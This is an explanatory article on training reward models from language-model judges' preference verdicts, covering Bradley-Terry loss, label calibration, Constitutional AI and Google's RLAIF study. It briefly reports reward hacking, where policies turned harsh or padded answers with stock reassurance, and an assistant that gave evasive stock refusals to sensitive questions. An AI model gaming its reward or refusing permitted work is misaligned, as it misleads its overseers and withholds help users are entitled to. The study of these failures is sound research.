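# Language model verdicts as preference signals for reward models

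## How a judge's answer becomes a training signal

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. This makes the model fluent and knowledgeable but doesn't make it reliably answer questions well, so developers train it further on evidence about which answers are better. At first, most of this evidence came from people who read two answers and picked one. Much of it now comes from another language model acting as a judge. The judge receives a question, one or more answers and some instructions, then picks a verdict from a fixed set of options, such as A or B, yes or no, or pass or fail. The model being trained, whose answers the judge reads, is called the policy.

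### Why train on preferences at all

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect more reward, and reward has to be a number. That number is easy to define for chess, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder example, a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors, and a crude attempt tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted, which is now called reward hacking. Demonstrating the task doesn't help if the robot's body is nothing like a person's, but people can still recognise a better attempt. The researchers therefore showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network to predict the choices and let the agent maximise the network's predictions.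 Contractors typically took three to five seconds per choice, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

Much the same argument applies to text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that for politeness, tone or harmlessness there is rarely a single correct response that a model could copy.

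### One comparison, followed through

The running example is a question asking who is president of South Africa. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The training record contains the prompt, the two answers and a hard label, which is 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A soft label would use probabilities instead, such as 0.9 and 0.1.

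The standard way of using such records comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and one ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer they replaced with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Finally, the policy answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. The same contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so one person's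 choice is weak evidence of which answer in a pair is better.

A language model can be the chooser in this pipeline instead of a person. Anthropic gave the contractor's role to a language model in its 2022 Constitutional AI work, and cost is an obvious reason why others followed. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more and one from a language model at under a cent. He also offers a rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. If the rule holds, I would take the bias in synthetic data seriously, because more labels average out noise but don't reduce bias.

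### The Bradley-Terry model

The reward model outputs one number per answer, while the data hold only choices between answers. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison, connects them. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%. Only the gap counts, so adding five to every reward changes nothing, and pairwise data can never reveal an absolute level of quality.

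Training consists of choosing the reward model's parameters so that these probabilities fit the labels. Write μ for the label's probability that A is better. The cross-entropy loss on one pair is

loss = −μ log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A).

With a hard label for A, μ is 1 and the loss simplifies to −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, and 1.31 if it scores A lower by 1. Christiano and colleagues already used the general form, with μ = 0.5 for a tie.

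Training a reward model on a judge's verdicts is a two-class classification problem. The input is a pair of answers, the label is the judge's verdict ("A wins" or "B wins"), and the loss is the one that ordinary classifiers minimise. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fit is a logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) makes the same reduction for neural networks, with the added constraint that swapping the answers must flip the sign of the reward gap.

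The slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap is the predicted probability minus the label μ. With a hard label of 1, training on the pair always widens the gap, because the predicted probability never quite reaches 1. A soft label of 0.7 widens the gap only until it reaches 0.85, where the predicted probability is also 0.7, and narrows any gap larger than that.

Sun and colleagues also explain that the formula assumes each answer has a fixed utility, each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators. These assumptions are reasonable for a large group of annotators but less natural for a single judge that always outputs its most likely verdict, because that judge gives the same hard label whether the two answers are nearly tied or one is far better.

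### What to ask the judge, and what to read

Developers can put the question to the judge in several forms, and with each they can use either the written verdict or the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. If it gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" 0.20, dividing 0.60 by their sum of 0.80 gives A a soft label of 0.75.

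| Form of judgement | Written verdict | Probabilities of the option tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | The winner, as a hard label | A soft label, such as 0.75 and 0.25 |
| A, B or tie, or degrees of preference | A winner, a tie or a step on the scale | A probability for each step |
| Yes or no on one answer | 1 or 0 | The probability of yes |
| Score from 1 to 10 | A whole number | A weighted average, such as 7.1 |

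Pairwise choices can be used directly in the Bradley-Terry loss, but they are subject to position bias, the judge's tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first (or second) in the prompt. Degrees of preference contain more information, but developers have mostly discarded it. Lambert describes early work that used an eight-point scale, from A far better to B far better, but still reduced each rating to a binary label before training. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength of preference to set how far the preferred answer's reward had to exceed the other's. Meta dropped this margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

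With yes-or-no questions and scores, a judge assesses one answer at a time, so it can mark both answers as bad. InstructGPT's contractors gave both kinds of judgement, rating overall quality from 1 to 7 and marking yes or no for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice. A developer can turn scores into preferences by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. Two answers that both get a 7 yield no preference, unless the judge's probabilities for each score separate them.

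A judge's probabilities were simple to read when it answered immediately. Lambert notes that developers used to end the prompt with "The answer is:" and compare the probabilities of A and B, but that judges now more commonly explain their reasoning before choosing. The probability of the final letter then depends on that reasoning. It measures how firmly the letter follows from the reasoning, but not how likely it is that new reasoning might lead to a different verdict. Running the judge several times and counting the verdicts captures this uncertainty, but takes several times as much compute.

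### Two routes to the policy

Verdicts can train a reward model, which then scores the policy's answers, or they can serve as the reward themselves. Christiano and colleagues rejected direct human reward because reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could watch. An inexpensive language model judge weakens that objection because it can grade each answer as the policy produces it, either with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail or with the probability of a pass. A reward model learns from thousands of labels, so isolated mistakes partly cancel before they reach the policy, whereas with direct reward each mistake affects the policy immediately.

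On either route, the policy may learn to give answers that score well for bad reasons. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training maximises the expected reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's. The size of the rewards therefore matters as well as their order, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving τ.

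Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for the reinforcement step. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If six of eight answers pass, each pass gets +0.58 and each fail gets −1.73. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with 0-or-1 rewards the update is the contrast between passing and failing answers multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G answers pass. This factor is largest when half the answers pass and zero when all pass or all fail, so unanimous groups provide no training signal. They reported that 44% of groups of eight were unanimous on a large set of mathematics problems.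 The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples more prompts to fill the batch. Using a judge's probabilities as rewards would break many of these ties, but not always usefully, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so rewards between 0.97 and 0.99 can change the policy as much as rewards between 0.1 and 0.9.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

A judge can be good in three ways that are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a reference, such as a known correct answer or a human majority. Correct ranking means that better answers get higher scores. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 80% of the verdicts given at 80% confidence are right. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) formally defines calibration as the condition that predictions made with confidence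 p are correct with probability p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A judge can rank answers correctly even when its scores are wrong. Suppose three answers deserve 2, 5 and 9 out of 10, and a lenient judge scores them 7, 8 and 9. The order is correct, but with a pass mark of 6, the judge wrongly passes the first two. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right.

Accuracy can likewise come without calibration. Here are ten invented A-or-B verdicts from two judges that pick the same option every time:

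| Verdicts | Number right | Judge 1's probability | Judge 2's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 4 of 5 | 99% | 80% |
| 6 to 10 | 3 of 5 | 95% | 60% |

Both judges are right seven times out of ten. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups verdicts of similar probability into bins and averages the gaps between each bin's average probability and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Judge 1's gaps are 19 and 35 points, for an error of 27 points. Judge 2's error is zero. Ten verdicts are far too few to measure this in practice. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out that the measure does not show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident.

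The two judges' verdicts are identical as hard labels, so they train identical reward models, but they differ a great deal as soft labels. On verdicts 6 to 10, judge 2's 60% trains the reward model toward a gap of 0.41, while judge 1's 95% trains it toward a gap of 2.94, including on the two pairs where the verdict is wrong.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that miscalibration in neural networks could worsen even as classification error fell. The common fix, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this changes the model's confidence but not its classification accuracy. Dividing judge 1's log odds by 4 would lower its probabilities of 99% and 95% to about 76% and 68%, much closer to the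 true values, without changing any verdicts.

Such a repair is worth making only if it changes the policy. Work from 2022 to late 2026 bears on whether a language model that supplies preferences needs only to pick the right option or must also be right about how sure it is.

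## Constitutional AI: an A-or-B question whose probabilities became labels

Crowdworkers labelling preference data for Anthropic had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant trained on that data often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions and sometimes kept refusing for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with a language model's verdicts, while people continued to judge helpfulness. The model based its verdicts on a short list of written principles called a constitution.

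Only the second stage of the method used verdicts, which came from the A-or-B question. In the first stage, a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a principle and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewrites to get a starting policy.

### The question and the label

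The starting policy wrote two answers to each provoking prompt. The judge received the conversation, one principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), in a prompt that ended with "The answer is:". In the main version the judge was a pretrained language model not yet trained as an assistant, so the researchers put a few solved examples before the question. The judge wrote no explanation. The researchers took its log probabilities for (A) and (B), rescaled the probabilities to add up to one and used them as a soft label.

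The lettered options make these probabilities usable. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out that without listed options a model's probability is spread over many wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". The probability of any one wording means little. If the model sees the options first and only has to name a letter, each answer corresponds to a single token. Without lettered options, the problem would be worse for paragraph-long answers, because a paragraph's probability depends heavily on how predictable its wording is.

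Anthropic wrote 16 principles, which overlap a good deal, and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one, the judge chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Under another, it chooses the response more suitable for children, and under a few it is told to avoid answers that are preachy or accusatory. The researchers admit that they chose the principles in an ad hoc way, but they found that using all 16 made the reward model's scores more robust than using a single principle throughout. Because each pair was judged under only one principle, any averaging over the different wordings happens when the reward model fits thousands of pairs, not in the individual labels.

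People wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 provoking prompts, and a model wrote the rest. Each prompt gave one comparison. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a single reward model, so the judge labelled about 57% of the data. They then trained the final policy by reinforcement learning against that reward model.

Crowdworkers found the resulting policies more harmless than those trained on human harmlessness labels, and not much less helpful. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because these workers were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, whereas the instructions behind the older human labels had probably favoured evasion. With too much training, the new policies also showed reward hacking, becoming overly harsh or adding "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provoking prompts.

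### The test on 438 comparisons

Before using a model for this job, the researchers tested whether models could pick the better of two answers. They already had 221 comparisons, for which they had written conversations and ranked two possible replies to each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models could by then get well over 90% of these right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms, including cases where a harmless and helpful reply should beat an evasive one.

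The researchers compared two kinds of evaluator on the combined 438 comparisons. Reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preference labels scored both replies, and counted as right if the better reply got the higher score. Language models without that training answered the A-or-B question. Accuracy rose with model size, and larger models improved significantly more with chain of thought, meaning reasoning that the model writes out before its verdict. Sampling five chains of thought and averaging the resulting probabilities improved accuracy slightly further. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the language models using chain of thought were becoming competitive with the human-trained reward models, and the researchers expected larger ones to match them.

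The test was a reasonable but modest basis for going ahead. With 438 items and accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between evaluators mean little. The reference answers were also the researchers' own rankings. The test checked only which option the judge picked, so it can't show whether the judge's probabilities make good labels.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels

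The paper covers that second matter in one short paragraph, in a list of strategies that "qualitatively" seemed to give more diverse and better responses. It reports no win rates or accuracies for the different kinds of label.

Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones for the judge that answered immediately. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, and a plot showed that the 52-billion-parameter judge's probabilities on the new comparisons were reasonably well calibrated. But they didn't train on soft labels that were deliberately made less calibrated, so the explanation remains a guess. Soft labels might have helped simply because they were less extreme than 0 and 1.

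Chain of thought made soft labels harder to get. The reasoning usually stated which option was better before the judge reached the final letter, so the letter's probability came out close to 0 or 1, an effect that later experiments measured directly. Policies trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a chosen range to the nearest end of it. With a range of 20% to 80%, a probability of 0.97 becomes 0.80 and one of 0.55 doesn't change. That range improved results slightly. A range of 40% to 60% improved them further, and the researchers used it for their main results with chain of thought.

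When Bai and colleagues added chain of thought, they also replaced the pretrained judge with their helpful assistant, because it wrote better reasoning. They had already trained that assistant with reinforcement learning, which Kadavath and colleagues found makes a model's probabilities too extreme even without written reasoning. Some of the overconfidence that Bai and colleagues attributed to the reasoning may have come from the change of model.

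### The gap that each label asks for

The Bradley-Terry loss explains why the choice of label could matter this much. Training on a label μ settles where the predicted probability equals μ, which puts the reward gap at

r(A) − r(B) = ln(μ / (1 − μ)).

The best reward gap for a label of 0.8 is ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, and for a label of 0.6 it is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With a hard label of 1, the denominator is zero, so no finite gap is best. The table also shows each label's push on the gap during training, calculated as the label minus the predicted probability. Positive values widen the gap.

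| Label for A | Best gap | Push when the gap is 0 | Push when the gap is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | +0.10 | −0.35 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | +0.49 | +0.04 |
| 1 (hard) | none | +0.50 | +0.05 |

At a gap of 3, the reward model already gives A a 95% chance of being preferred, yet training on the hard label still widens the gap. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes training on hard labels prone to overfitting, and that a label of 1 is inaccurate for any pair in which one answer is only slightly better. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities drifting towards 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. It adds a penalty that grows as the probability nears 1, which guarantees a finite optimum.

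Real reward models don't reach infinite gaps because training stops after a limited number of steps and one set of parameters has to fit many similar pairs whose labels may conflict. Suppose ten nearly identical pairs carry eight hard labels for A and two for B. On average, these labels affect training as a soft label of 0.8 would, so the best common gap is again 1.39. Kadavath and colleagues used this equivalence to train models to predict whether they could answer a question. If a model got a question right in 20 of 30 attempts, the training data contained 20 copies of the question marked as known and 10 marked as unknown.

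Hard labels lose the judge's uncertainty when they always record the more likely option. Ten verdicts that each give A a probability of 0.8, for example, all become labels for A. Human labels keep some of the uncertainty because annotators disagree with one another. Sampling each hard label from the judge's probabilities would also keep it, but the labels would be noisier.

Coarse labels can even work better than finer ones if there are enough of them. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges to predict how people's preferences divide. Training on 5,000 prompts, with probabilities taken from ten annotations each, improved on the untrained judge but did worse than training on a larger set of binary labels. The paper attributes the larger set's advantage to its greater diversity.

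### Why throwing away confidence might help

Clamping probabilities to 40–60% gives 0.65 and 0.99 the same label, but this loses little useful information when nearly all of the judge's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Almost all the clamped labels are then either 0.4 or 0.6, so they amount to hard verdicts with a modest gap between the two targets.

This is close to label smoothing, an established technique that replaces a label of 1 with a slightly lower number. *GRAM* (2025), which trains language models as reward models, shows that its version of label smoothing is a Bradley-Terry loss with an added regularisation term. Smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on one evaluation and from 82.1% to 83.6% on another, without using any information about how sure anyone was of a particular pair.

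The clamp helps when the reward model can memorise the judge's mistakes, but hurts when the model can only average over them. In an invented example, a judge is right 75% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 99%. On the quarter of pairs that the judge gets wrong, the raw label trains the reward model towards a gap of 4.60 in the wrong direction, and the clamped label towards a gap of only 0.41. If the reward model is flexible enough to memorise individual pairs, the clamp greatly reduces the harm from these wrong labels. If the reward model can't tell the wrong verdicts from the right ones, it fits their average. The raw labels average 0.745, which gives a gap of 1.07, close to the 1.10 that 75% accuracy warrants. The clamped labels average 0.55, which gives a gap of only 0.20.

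Clamping also changes the balance of the training data. The human helpfulness comparisons in the same mixture recorded a worker's choice, presumably as hard labels. When the reward model scores two responses equally, a hard label produces a gradient five times as large as a label of 0.6 does. Clamping therefore gave the judge's verdicts less weight relative to the human ones and kept the reward differences for harmlessness small. With the usual penalty for drift, smaller differences also keep the policy closer to its starting point. Either effect could explain why clamped labels led to less extreme responses, even if calibration played no part. Bai and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities, so their result alone can't show that a judge's confidence should be accurate.

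Soft labels do not always work better than hard ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) trained reward models that score each step of a solution. The soft label for a step was an estimate, from eight sampled completions, of how likely the step was to lead to a correct answer. Soft and hard labels performed about equally well before the researchers filtered out unreliable data, but hard labels were substantially better afterward. A correct step often got a soft label below 1 because some completion went wrong later, and eight samples give only a rough estimate in any case. The soft labels therefore measured the prospects of the rest of the solution, although the reward model was meant to score whether the step itself was correct. A judge's A-or-B probability at least measures the right thing, but it also has to be a decent estimate.

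### The grounds for expecting calibration

Bai and colleagues expected their soft labels to be decent estimates because of work by Kadavath and colleagues, also at Anthropic. That team tested pretrained models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models were well calibrated, even on a test built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and solved examples in the prompt.

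Calibration also depended on the form of the question. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration worse. When asked whether a proposed answer was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. Judging its own answers was harder, and without solved examples its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback harmed calibration more. Models trained that way looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their log odds by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. The same temperature would turn a probability of 99% into 86%. Unlike clamping, this scaling still gives a more confident verdict a stronger label.

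Anthropic's main judge, a large pretrained model given two lettered options and solved examples, therefore worked in about the best conditions that Kadavath and colleagues had identified. The subject matter was less favourable because, unlike the answer to a trivia question, the less harmful of two replies is partly a matter of opinion. A probability of 80% can then be calibrated only against somebody's opinion, and the plot in *Constitutional AI* used the research team's.

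### Judges measured since 2025

Most judges today are instruction-tuned models, the kind Kadavath and colleagues found miscalibrated. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, testing pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of six recent open models on general knowledge questions with four lettered options. Tuning raised accuracy and worsened calibration in all six. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, for example, went from 67.7% to 73.0% accuracy in its usual chat format, while its calibration error rose from 4 to 24 percentage points. The average increase in calibration error was about 16 points.

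The same experiments showed a bias relevant to models judging their own work. On average, the models gave an answer a probability of being true about 16 points higher when the prompt presented it as their own reply than when the same answer came from the user.

These were knowledge questions, but results on actual judging are at least as bad. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) read the A and B probabilities of eight judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 63.4% of the time with a calibration error of 34.5 points, which puts its average confidence at about 98% if it was overconfident throughout. GPT-4o was right about half the time, with an error of 45 points. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did far better, with 78.3% accuracy and an error of 6.8 points. The figures for the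 weakest judges need some caution, because two of them scored below 30% when guessing between the two options would get about half right.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a judge's probabilities for A and B on 490 pairs, most of them above 0.8 or below 0.2. Where the probability of A averaged 0.98, A was the better answer only 61% of the time. Used as a soft label, 0.98 corresponds to a reward gap of 3.89, but a 61% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.45. Anthropic's clamp, which limits probabilities to 40–60%, would have given 0.41. Where the probability of A averaged 0.03, A still won 31% of the time. The raw label corresponds to a gap of −3.48, the win rate to −0.80 and the clamped label to −0.41. For a judge like this one, clamping is a crude recalibration, but its labels are much closer to the actual win rates than the raw probabilities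 are.

Landesberg got better-calibrated probabilities by asking the judge to state in words how likely A was to be better, which cut the average error per bin from 0.27 to 0.12. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that stating confidence in words improved calibration on three benchmarks. The newest commercial models kept their accuracy when asked this way, while models from before 2025 lost some. Reading token probabilities, as *Constitutional AI* did, suited a pretrained model in 2022 but is a worse default for a tuned judge now.

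Stated confidence has its own weaknesses. *Calibrating LLM Judges*, by Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues at Meta (2025), tested judges that reason before their verdict. The stated confidence of a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge had a calibration error of 14.5 points on JudgeBench but only 4.5 on RewardBench, an easier set. The researchers attribute the difference to the judge nearly always expressing high confidence, which looks well calibrated wherever the judge is nearly always right. They also tried measuring confidence as the share of ten repeated runs that agreed. Bai and colleagues had tried a similar method, averaging over several chains of thought, on their 438 comparisons but not for their training labels. On JudgeBench, agreement between runs was worse than stated confidence for the Llama judge, with an error of 24.3 points. It was better for a Qwen judge on human preferences, at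 8.3 points against 19.4. Sampling more chains of thought would therefore not reliably have given Anthropic calibrated labels.

Better models may not solve the problem either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

A developer can correct a judge's probabilities using a sample of known answers, but the correction may not carry over to other material. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) fitted corrections on one kind of task and applied them to another, across eight domains and thirteen judges, most of them small. A two-parameter correction from the old task did harm in 34% of transfers. Fitting a single temperature on just 16 labelled examples from the new task reduced that to 9%. So the temperature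 of 2.5 that worked on three evaluations in 2022 might not have worked on a fourth. Reinforcement learning also changes the material being judged, because the policy's answers change as it trains. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), earlier work that used a judge's probabilities as rewards had not measured their calibration on the policy's own answers during training.

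## Google's RLAIF study: a language model's labels against people's labels

Constitutional AI couldn't show whether a language model's preference labels are as good as people's, because its reward model learned from both kinds of label and its policy had also trained on rewritten answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues made the first direct comparison of the two kinds of label in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). They had released an early version in 2023. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and RLHF for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

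Google's researchers started with pairs of answers that people had already compared: 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and more than 40,000 pairs each for helpful and for harmless dialogue. The judge, the large version of Google's PaLM 2, compared the same pairs. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the judge's, then trained a policy against each. The policies started from the extra-small version of PaLM 2, and the baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning. The judge had been trained to follow instructions, but without reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues found that reinforcement learning damages calibration.

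### Asking twice, in both orders

For summaries, the researchers gave the judge a description of a good summary, the post and two candidates, and asked it to explain which candidate was better. They added the explanation and then "Preferred Summary=" to the end of the prompt, read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2", and rescaled them to add up to one. They repeated the whole procedure with the candidates swapped and averaged the two results.

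Suppose summary A comes first and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.70. With B first, the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for A. The judge picks the first summary both times, so its verdict changes from A to B. Averaging the two probabilities for A gives a label of 0.55, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20 in A's favour. Asking only once would have produced a gap of 0.85 in A's favour if A came first, or 0.41 in B's favour if B did.

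Averaging also reduces the effect of a judge's overconfidence on pairs where the verdict depends on position. If the judge gives "1", the response shown first, a probability of 0.99 in both orders, the averaged label is 0.50, a tie. But if it gives the same wrong response a probability of 0.99 in both orders, the average is still 0.99.

Averaging the scores from the two orders can hide a real preference when position bias is strong. Suppose A gets 0.98 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second, for an average of 0.54. If position adds a fixed amount to the log odds, averaging the log odds instead would cancel that amount and give A 0.70.

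### How strong position bias is

Lee and colleagues measured position bias as the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same position in both orders. They tested three sizes of PaLM 2 on summaries:

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Same position in both orders | Position it favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 78.0% | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
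| Extra-small | 62.7% | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

The extra-small judge's 56% reflects a real bias, because the judge almost always favoured the second position. A judge that guessed at random would also choose the same position about half the time, but it would favour the first and second positions equally.

The researchers compared the large judge's 78% agreement with human labels to an earlier estimate that people agreed with one another on 73–77% of comparisons in the same dataset. This makes the judge look better than it should, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident.

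More recent work often reports net bias, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first position. A judge that changes its verdict often but favours neither position has no net bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured 21 judges on chatbot answers and found net biases from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 had a net bias of 0.4 points and GPT-5.4 had 8.3. The Google study's PaLM 2 results convert to about 8 points for the large judge and 27 for the extra-small one. Some recent judges therefore have almost no net bias on chatbot answers, while others are no better than the large PaLM 2 judge.

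Low position bias on one kind of material doesn't guarantee low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a net bias of 4.1 points in that test, but *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons of summaries in which order affected this model's verdict. The model favoured the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) used the same measure as the Google study and found that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset. All eight judges in *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertising, were sensitive to order, and on average they gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time.

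Part of the variation probably comes from how close the two answers are in quality. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when they are similar. This matters for training because two answers sampled from the same policy are often similar.

Exposing a judge's position bias takes a second query with the answers swapped, not a repeat in the same order. Norman and colleagues found two judges that almost always repeated their own verdicts yet had net biases above 10 points. Lee and colleagues estimated that a comparison costs $0.06 even when both orders are queried, against $0.67 for a human label.

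### What human evaluators preferred

Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the baseline on 71% of summaries, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue.

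For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each response separately because many pairs were equally safe. They rated 88% of responses harmless for the model trained with AI labels, 76% for the model trained with human labels and 64% for the baseline. The judge had agreed with the human harmlessness labels on at most about 72% of pairs, so many of its disagreements with people may have been improvements by these evaluators' standards.

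Some of the gain over the baseline came from longer summaries, which averaged 164 characters with AI labels, 161 with human labels and 132 for the baseline. Adjusting for length cut the win rate from 71% to 59% with AI labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels, so the two kinds of label remained about equally good.

Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, with 74.2% against 79.3% on summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful dialogue. The test favoured the human-trained models, because the held-out labels came from the same source as their training labels. But accuracy also failed to predict the better policy when both reward models were trained on AI labels. The reward model was 77.9% accurate with labels from a short prompt without reasoning, and 74.2% accurate with labels from the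 detailed prompt with reasoning. Evaluators still preferred summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate model 59% of the time. This result comes from only one pair of policies, and the figure falls to 55% after adjusting for length, but it is a good reason not to choose between reward models on held-out accuracy alone.

The main result covers three tasks in which people judge short, everyday text. Lambert writes that academic work generally finds AI preference labels comparable to human ones, but that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

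### A judge no larger than the policy

The researchers repeated the summary experiment with a judge the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 extra-small. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% with the large judge. Adjusting for length reduced both figures to 59%.

This is surprising, because the judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs and had a strong position bias. Order averaging probably helped, since it turned many position-driven verdicts into near-ties. The reward model trained on these labels matched human preferences 66.4% of the time. It may have been more accurate than its training labels, because mistakes that contradict one another partly cancel during training, but the two percentages come from different samples.

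### Direct RLAIF: the judge's score as the reward

In a variant called direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model. The judge read one answer at a time and rated it from 1 to 10. Instead of using the most likely rating, the researchers multiplied each rating by its probability and added up the results:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10).

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the final score is the weighted average, 7.1. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1 and used them directly as rewards.

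With the extra-small judge, this policy beat the baseline on 74% of summaries and the policy from the same-size experiment on 60%, or 56% after adjusting for length. On helpful dialogue, where the judge was the same model checkpoint as the starting policy, it beat the baseline 66% of the time.

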